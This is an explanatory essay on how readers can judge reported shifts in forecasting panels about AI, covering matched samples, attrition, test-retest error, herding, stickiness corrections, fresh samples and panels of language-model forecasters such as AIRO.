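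One mathematician on the panel gave a low forecast because they thought AI could apply known techniques but was incapable of the deep creativity such problems required. An expert with a high forecast identified the right problem but the wrong company, pointing out that Google DeepMind was already working on Navier-Stokes.

Others gave low forecasts because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication before anyone can receive the money. A panelist who thought the question required an award could have expected AI to find a proof in 2026 and still have given almost no chance to 2027, the question's earliest date, so her low forecast would be weak evidence of her view of AI.

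The proof also caused a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models from both companies to reach a very similar solution to part of the problem. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had learned from their work, and OpenAI denied using it. AI contributed heavily by either account, so the dispute affects who deserves the prize more than whether AI helped solve the problem.

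Murphy and colleagues had said they hoped to repeat the Millennium question after a year. LEAP's eighth wave was the first to repeat any question, and it repeated only the one about AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the ninth wave, doesn't list the Millennium question among its subjects, and neither does the article on the tenth wave, which closed on 7 July 2026. An annual repeat would therefore have been due in August or September, in the weeks around the announcement of the proof. If LEAP did ask the question then, an average over the whole wave would mix people who knew about the proof with people who didn't.

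Once panelists know the news, their forecasts for 2040 should all be close to 100%. Someone who had said 30% would go up by about 70 points and someone who had said 81% by about 19, so the panel would converge almost completely without any herding. Anyone who stayed at 60% would probably have missed the news or be reading the question more strictly.

The proof should have surprised panelists who said 30% much more than those who said 81%, especially if they doubted that AI could do creative mathematics at all. If the 30% group is reasoning consistently, it should now also make larger changes to related forecasts, such as AI's overall impact by 2040. The institute could check this by comparing the two groups' revisions on that question, after allowing for regression to the mean. If the former doubters accept the proof but change none of their other forecasts, they may be treating it as an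 exception, and their written explanations should show whether they have a reason.

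## How much can a reader learn from a reported shift in an AI panel?

Suppose a panel's organisers announce that experts' chance of transformative AI by 2040 has risen from 30% to 36% in a year. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A reader wants to know whether the experts really changed their minds, and whether she should change hers. She can get closer to an answer in five steps if the organisers publish a little more than the two averages:

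| | People | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered both times | 150 | 31% | 35% |
| Left | 50 | 27% | no answer |
| Joined | 30 | no answer | 41% |
| Everyone who answered | 200, then 180 | 30% | 36% |

A reader should first check that the organisers used the same wording, the same deadline and the same kind of average both times. A year without transformative AI should have lowered the forecasts slightly, but with a deadline of 2040 the effect is small enough to ignore.

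### Step one: keep the people who answered twice

The 150 people in the matched sample raised their average by four points, from 31% to 35%. The other two points came from changes in who was on the panel. The people who left had given lower forecasts than those who stayed, and the newcomers gave higher ones. Each of these changes added about a point.

This step has to come first because a later step divides the shift by a fraction, which would enlarge any composition effect still in the shift. If the organisers publish only overall averages, the reader can't tell whether turnover added to the rise or hid part of a larger one.

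### Step two: ask what the leavers might have answered

A quarter of the original panel, 50 people, is missing from the second wave. If all 50 had answered 0%, the original panel's average would have fallen to about 26%, and if all had answered 100%, it would have risen to about 51%. That range is too wide to be very useful. A more useful figure is that the leavers would have had to lower their forecasts by 12 points on average, from 27% to 15%, to cancel the rise among those who stayed.

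The reader may find that unlikely after a year in which most AI news pointed to faster progress. If she thinks the leavers' average could have changed by −4 to +8 points, she can conclude that the original panel's average rose by between two and five points. Her range is a judgement that another reader might not share, but stating it shows how much of the conclusion depends on the leavers, who were not asked again.

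### Step three: compare the shift with test-retest error

Suppose the organisers also asked 40 panelists the same question twice within a week, and the differences between the two answers had a standard deviation of 12 points. If nobody's belief had changed all year, errors of that size would typically move the average of 150 people by only about one point (12/√150). A four-point rise is therefore very unlikely to come from independent errors. In a matched sample of 20 people, the same errors would typically move the average by 2.7 points, so the reader couldn't rule them out as the cause of the rise.

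If the actual revisions over the year had a standard deviation of 16 points, the usual margin of error for the average would be about 2.6 points either way. Retest error would account for more than half of the variation between individual revisions, since its variance (12²) is 56% of theirs (16²). If a journalist then picked out the expert who moved the most, and her forecast had risen by 24 points, her belief would probably have risen by only about 13, assuming that beliefs and errors both follow bell curves.

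The one-week retest can also reveal an error that everyone shares. If the average answer rises during a week with no news, the whole panel may be shifting upward because of practice or second thoughts. But a retest of only 40 people would miss a shared error of one or two points.

If an AI panel has no retest, a reader could use the test-retest correlation from another survey. In the Dutch household survey, these correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7. If the panel's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points in each wave, a correlation of 0.5 implies that the retest differences also have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the average of 150 people would typically move by 1.2 points. The conclusion about the four-point rise would still hold, but AI experts may be more or less consistent than Dutch households.

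### Step four: count the independent opinions

The first three steps are about whether the panel changed its answers. How good that change is as evidence about AI is a separate matter, and it depends on how many independent opinions lie behind it. The formula for the effective number of opinions works for revisions too, if *r* is the correlation between panelists' errors in judging how far the year's evidence should move them. If each revision typically misses the right one by 16 points, the figures are:

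| Correlation of errors | Independent opinions among 150 | Typical error of the average revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1.3 points |
| 0.02 | 38 | 2.6 points |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 5.2 points |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 8.8 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the typical error larger than the shift. The panel has almost certainly raised its forecast, but the right response to the evidence could have been no rise or a rise of ten points.

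A correlation of zero is unrealistic even for a panel that never shows its members the results. In the European Central Bank's survey, Johnson and colleagues found strong dependence between forecasters' errors. Showing the results should raise the correlation further. The reader can't estimate *r* from the revisions, since 150 people responding correctly to a breakthrough can look like 150 people following one another. Errors on questions with known outcomes are a better guide, though people may have copied each other less on easy questions.

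It also matters which result the panelists saw. If they saw only the first average of 30%, imitating it would have drawn lower estimates up and higher ones down. Those who stayed had started at an average of 31%, so imitation would have lowered their average slightly and can't explain a rise of four points. If panelists were imitating anything, it was probably views that had already shifted, such as those of colleagues or a well-known forecaster, or the panel's own answers to related questions during the year.

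Suppose 50 of the 150 tried an unreleased AI system and raised their forecasts by six points. The other 100 noticed that opinion in the field was shifting and raised theirs by three. The average rises by four points, half of it from the followers, and every panelist has moved up. All the evidence behind this shift concerns one system, even though the shift is so uniform that it looks like 150 people reaching the same conclusion separately. If the system is as good as it seemed, the followers were right to move and perhaps should have moved further, but if the demonstration was misleading, all 150 panelists made the same mistake.

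### Step five: correct for stickiness

If panelists close only a fraction *k* of the gap between their old answer and their current belief, the reader can estimate the gap by dividing the revision by *k*:

| *k* | Gap implied by a 4-point revision | Current belief | Gap if she had used the 6-point headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.3 points | 44.3% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 39% | 12 points |
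| 0.8 | 5 points | 36% | 7.5 points |

A small published rise could therefore hide a large change of mind, but the correction also increases the uncertainty. When *k* is 0.3, the 2.6-point margin of error from step three becomes nearly 9 points, and the range of 2 to 5 points from step two becomes roughly 7 to 17.

The gap equals the year's change in belief only if the panelists had no catching up left to do when the year began. That is a fair assumption if the first wave was the first time anyone had asked them. In later waves, the old answer may itself lag behind an older change of belief, and the reader has to subtract what was left over:

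*change in belief = revision / k − previous revision × (1 − k) / k*

If the panel also rose by four points the year before and *k* is 0.5, the change in belief this year is 8 − 4 = 4 points. A panel that rises by the same amount every year can be sticky and still report the right yearly change, although its forecast stays too low. The correction matters most when a panel moves after a period of little change.

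Choosing *k* is the weakest part of the procedure. The estimate for American inflation forecasts is 0.45 per quarter. If catching up depends on time, *k* is about 0.91 over a year, and a reported shift of four points implies a rise of only 4.4 points in justified belief. If it depends on the number of waves, *k* stays at 0.45 and the implied rise is nearly nine points. Individuals may also overreact. If they respond 50% more strongly than the evidence warrants, as Bordalo and colleagues estimated for economic forecasters, *k* is 1.5 and the implied rise is only 2.7 points.

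LEAP experts' ratings of AI's impact rose by 0.20 levels in a matched sample, so a reader could start at step two. A *k* of 0.5 would double the rise to 0.40 levels, but nobody has estimated *k* for this panel.

### When the corrections pull in opposite directions

Stickiness makes a small shift understate how much beliefs have changed. Herding makes a uniform shift overstate how much evidence lies behind it, and may also make the shift itself larger. If some of the four points came from imitation, the reader should subtract them before dividing by *k*, because they weren't part of anyone's slow response to evidence of their own. The table shows the change in belief that remains:

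| Points due to imitation | *k* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 4 | 2.5 |

When imitation accounts for two points and *k* is 0.5, the two corrections cancel and the reader is back at four points, but they still change her explanation of the shift. She might have thought at first that 150 people had each found reason to raise their forecasts by four points, but she now thinks that a third of them saw evidence that should have moved them by 12 points and the rest had no new evidence of their own.

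The results range from 2.5 to 13.3 points, before allowing for sampling error or for the people who left. All of them are rises, so the reader can be fairly confident about the direction of the change but not its size. She can be confident that experts who answered both surveys raised their average from 31% to 35%, and a headline reporting that would have been more accurate than the original.

### A fresh sample

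The organisers could narrow the range by asking newly sampled experts the question. Long-running social surveys often do this. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) describes an American study that followed 21,500 pupils from the eighth grade until 2000 and added new ones in 1990 and 1992. It also uses a hypothetical two-wave panel to show how a new sample can correct for dropout even when people leave because of what they now think.

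In a simple version of the calculation, the fresh sample stands in for the whole original panel. Suppose its average is 34%. Three quarters of the original panel stayed and now average 35%, so the missing quarter must average *x*, where

*0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × x = 34*

This gives 31%, four points above the leavers' old average of 27%, so the leavers would have moved as much as everyone else. The estimate is rough because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the fresh sample's error by four. With 100 new people whose answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the fresh average has a sampling error of 1.5 points, which becomes six points in the estimate for the leavers.

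New people also have no old answers to stick to. If the fresh average were 39%, the same calculation would put the leavers at 51%, up 24 points in a year. A more plausible explanation would be that the long-standing members now believe about 39% but have moved their answers only halfway there, which is what a *k* of 0.5 implies. A fresh average close to 35% would be evidence against strong stickiness. The 30 people who joined the panel can't settle this, because there are too few of them and the organisers may have found them through existing members.

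New experts can still share the field's mistakes. They may also have read about the panel's first result, so the organisers should ask them about this after they answer.

### Reasons that name new evidence

Written explanations can show what moved a forecast. Experts wrote over 460,000 words of explanation in LEAP's first three waves, and Murphy and colleagues put the average explanation at 92 words, which is long enough to name a test result or a company's plans. A reader studying a shift should count the separate pieces of evidence in the explanations, not the people who cite them. If 45 panelists raise their forecasts and all cite the same benchmark score, the reader has learned about one score and 45 people's opinions of its importance.

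The reader should also check when the evidence appeared. A result that came out before the first wave can't be news to the field, though it may be news to the panelist. If her own forecast already accounted for the result, she shouldn't raise that forecast again by the full amount just because the panel has caught up. She can still learn from the panel how experts interpret the result.

Evidence can also improve a great deal while a forecast hardly moves. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier, but that they felt somewhat more confident. They had been using the length of the coding tasks AI can complete to estimate when AI would replace programmers at a leading AI company. It was unclear what length of task would be enough, so they added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue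 and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

For the second method, they track how far the speed-up exceeds 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. They then extrapolate from how long this excess takes to double. Another forecaster can check the measurements or object to the extrapolation. A panel that publishes only a median would show almost no change after an update like this, and its readers would miss most of what the forecasters had learned.

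Panelists who changed their forecasts to match their colleagues' can usually find a recent result to cite as the reason. A panelist's explanation is therefore more convincing if she said in advance that such a result would change her forecast.

### Short-term questions with known outcomes

LEAP includes some questions that resolved as early as the end of 2025, partly so that the organisers can check whether people who are accurate in the short term have different long-term views. These outcomes can also help the reader choose *k*. Suppose the panel in the headline revised its forecasts on short-term questions by an average of five points toward the eventual outcome, and typically ended up five points short of it. The panel closed half the gap, so 0.5 would be a reasonable value to try on the 2040 question.

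A reader needs two waves of forecasts to see how a panel's answers change, because one wave shows only whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one set of median forecasts with the outcomes. The forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They underestimated the score on a third test, Cybench, by 20 points. These errors may come from low first guesses, slow updating or a surprising year, and a reader can't tell which from a single forecast per question.

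Short-term accuracy also leaves out much of what the 2040 question depends on. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how quickly companies will adopt AI or governments will restrict it.

### Forecasts from language models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by several language models, which have no careers to protect and don't get tired of answering. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs weekly, and each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of four models' forecasts. The organisers select these models by their scores on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family.

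The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results for a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity. LEAP's experts had answered a similar question in May and June:

| Deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The median forecast of a panel of AI models can also change because the panel's membership changes. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%, which is the average of the middle two. If a new model that forecasts 1% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even though no remaining model had changed its forecast. If a new model that forecasts 10% replaced Opus 5 instead, the median would rise to between 6.75% and 7.5%.

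Replacing a panel member could easily shift the figure. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, with no time limit. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models did not give significantly higher answers than older ones after controlling for price and other differences.

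Organisers can separate the effect of replacing panel members from the effect of news more easily with AI models than with people. In the week of a change, they can run the old and new sets of models on the same questions. If the old set has gone from 6% to 6.2% since the previous week and the new set gives 7%, then 0.2 percentage points of the shift came from the old models' response to the week's news and 0.8 from the replacement. This works until a company withdraws an old model, which is a form of attrition.

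They can also measure retest error at any time. Kauk put the question to every model five times on one day, and the test-retest reliability of a single answer was 0.54, about the same as for the least consistent answers in the Dutch survey. Averaging the five answers raised the reliability to 0.85. Together with the spread between models, these figures imply that a single answer typically missed the model's own average by about four percentage points, on a question where the usual answer was 10%. AIRO's models do their own research, so their errors may be larger or smaller, but a small change from one week to the next could be noise.

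The harder problem is that models learn from what people have written. The middle 90% of answers from Kauk's models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers asked the same question. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models' agreement probably reflects training data that includes published polls. Models released since March 2026 agree even more closely than earlier ones. Hundreds of models could therefore add very few independent opinions to those of the experts.

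Adding weaker models can also make a group's forecasts worse. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on short-term questions. A team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant, while a team of all 274 programs trailed by 12.08 points. The best programs' record is a good reason to consult them about next year's benchmark scores, but it is much weaker evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2040.

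If a model ensemble's answer also rises after the panel in the headline publishes its rise to 36%, the models may have found the announcement online. The organisers could run the ensemble on the same question shortly before they publish, and again afterwards with the announcement blocked for one copy of each model and visible to another. Any difference between the copies' answers would show how much the announcement influenced them. A rise that appeared before publication would support the experts' shift better, though the models and the experts could still have drawn on the same news.
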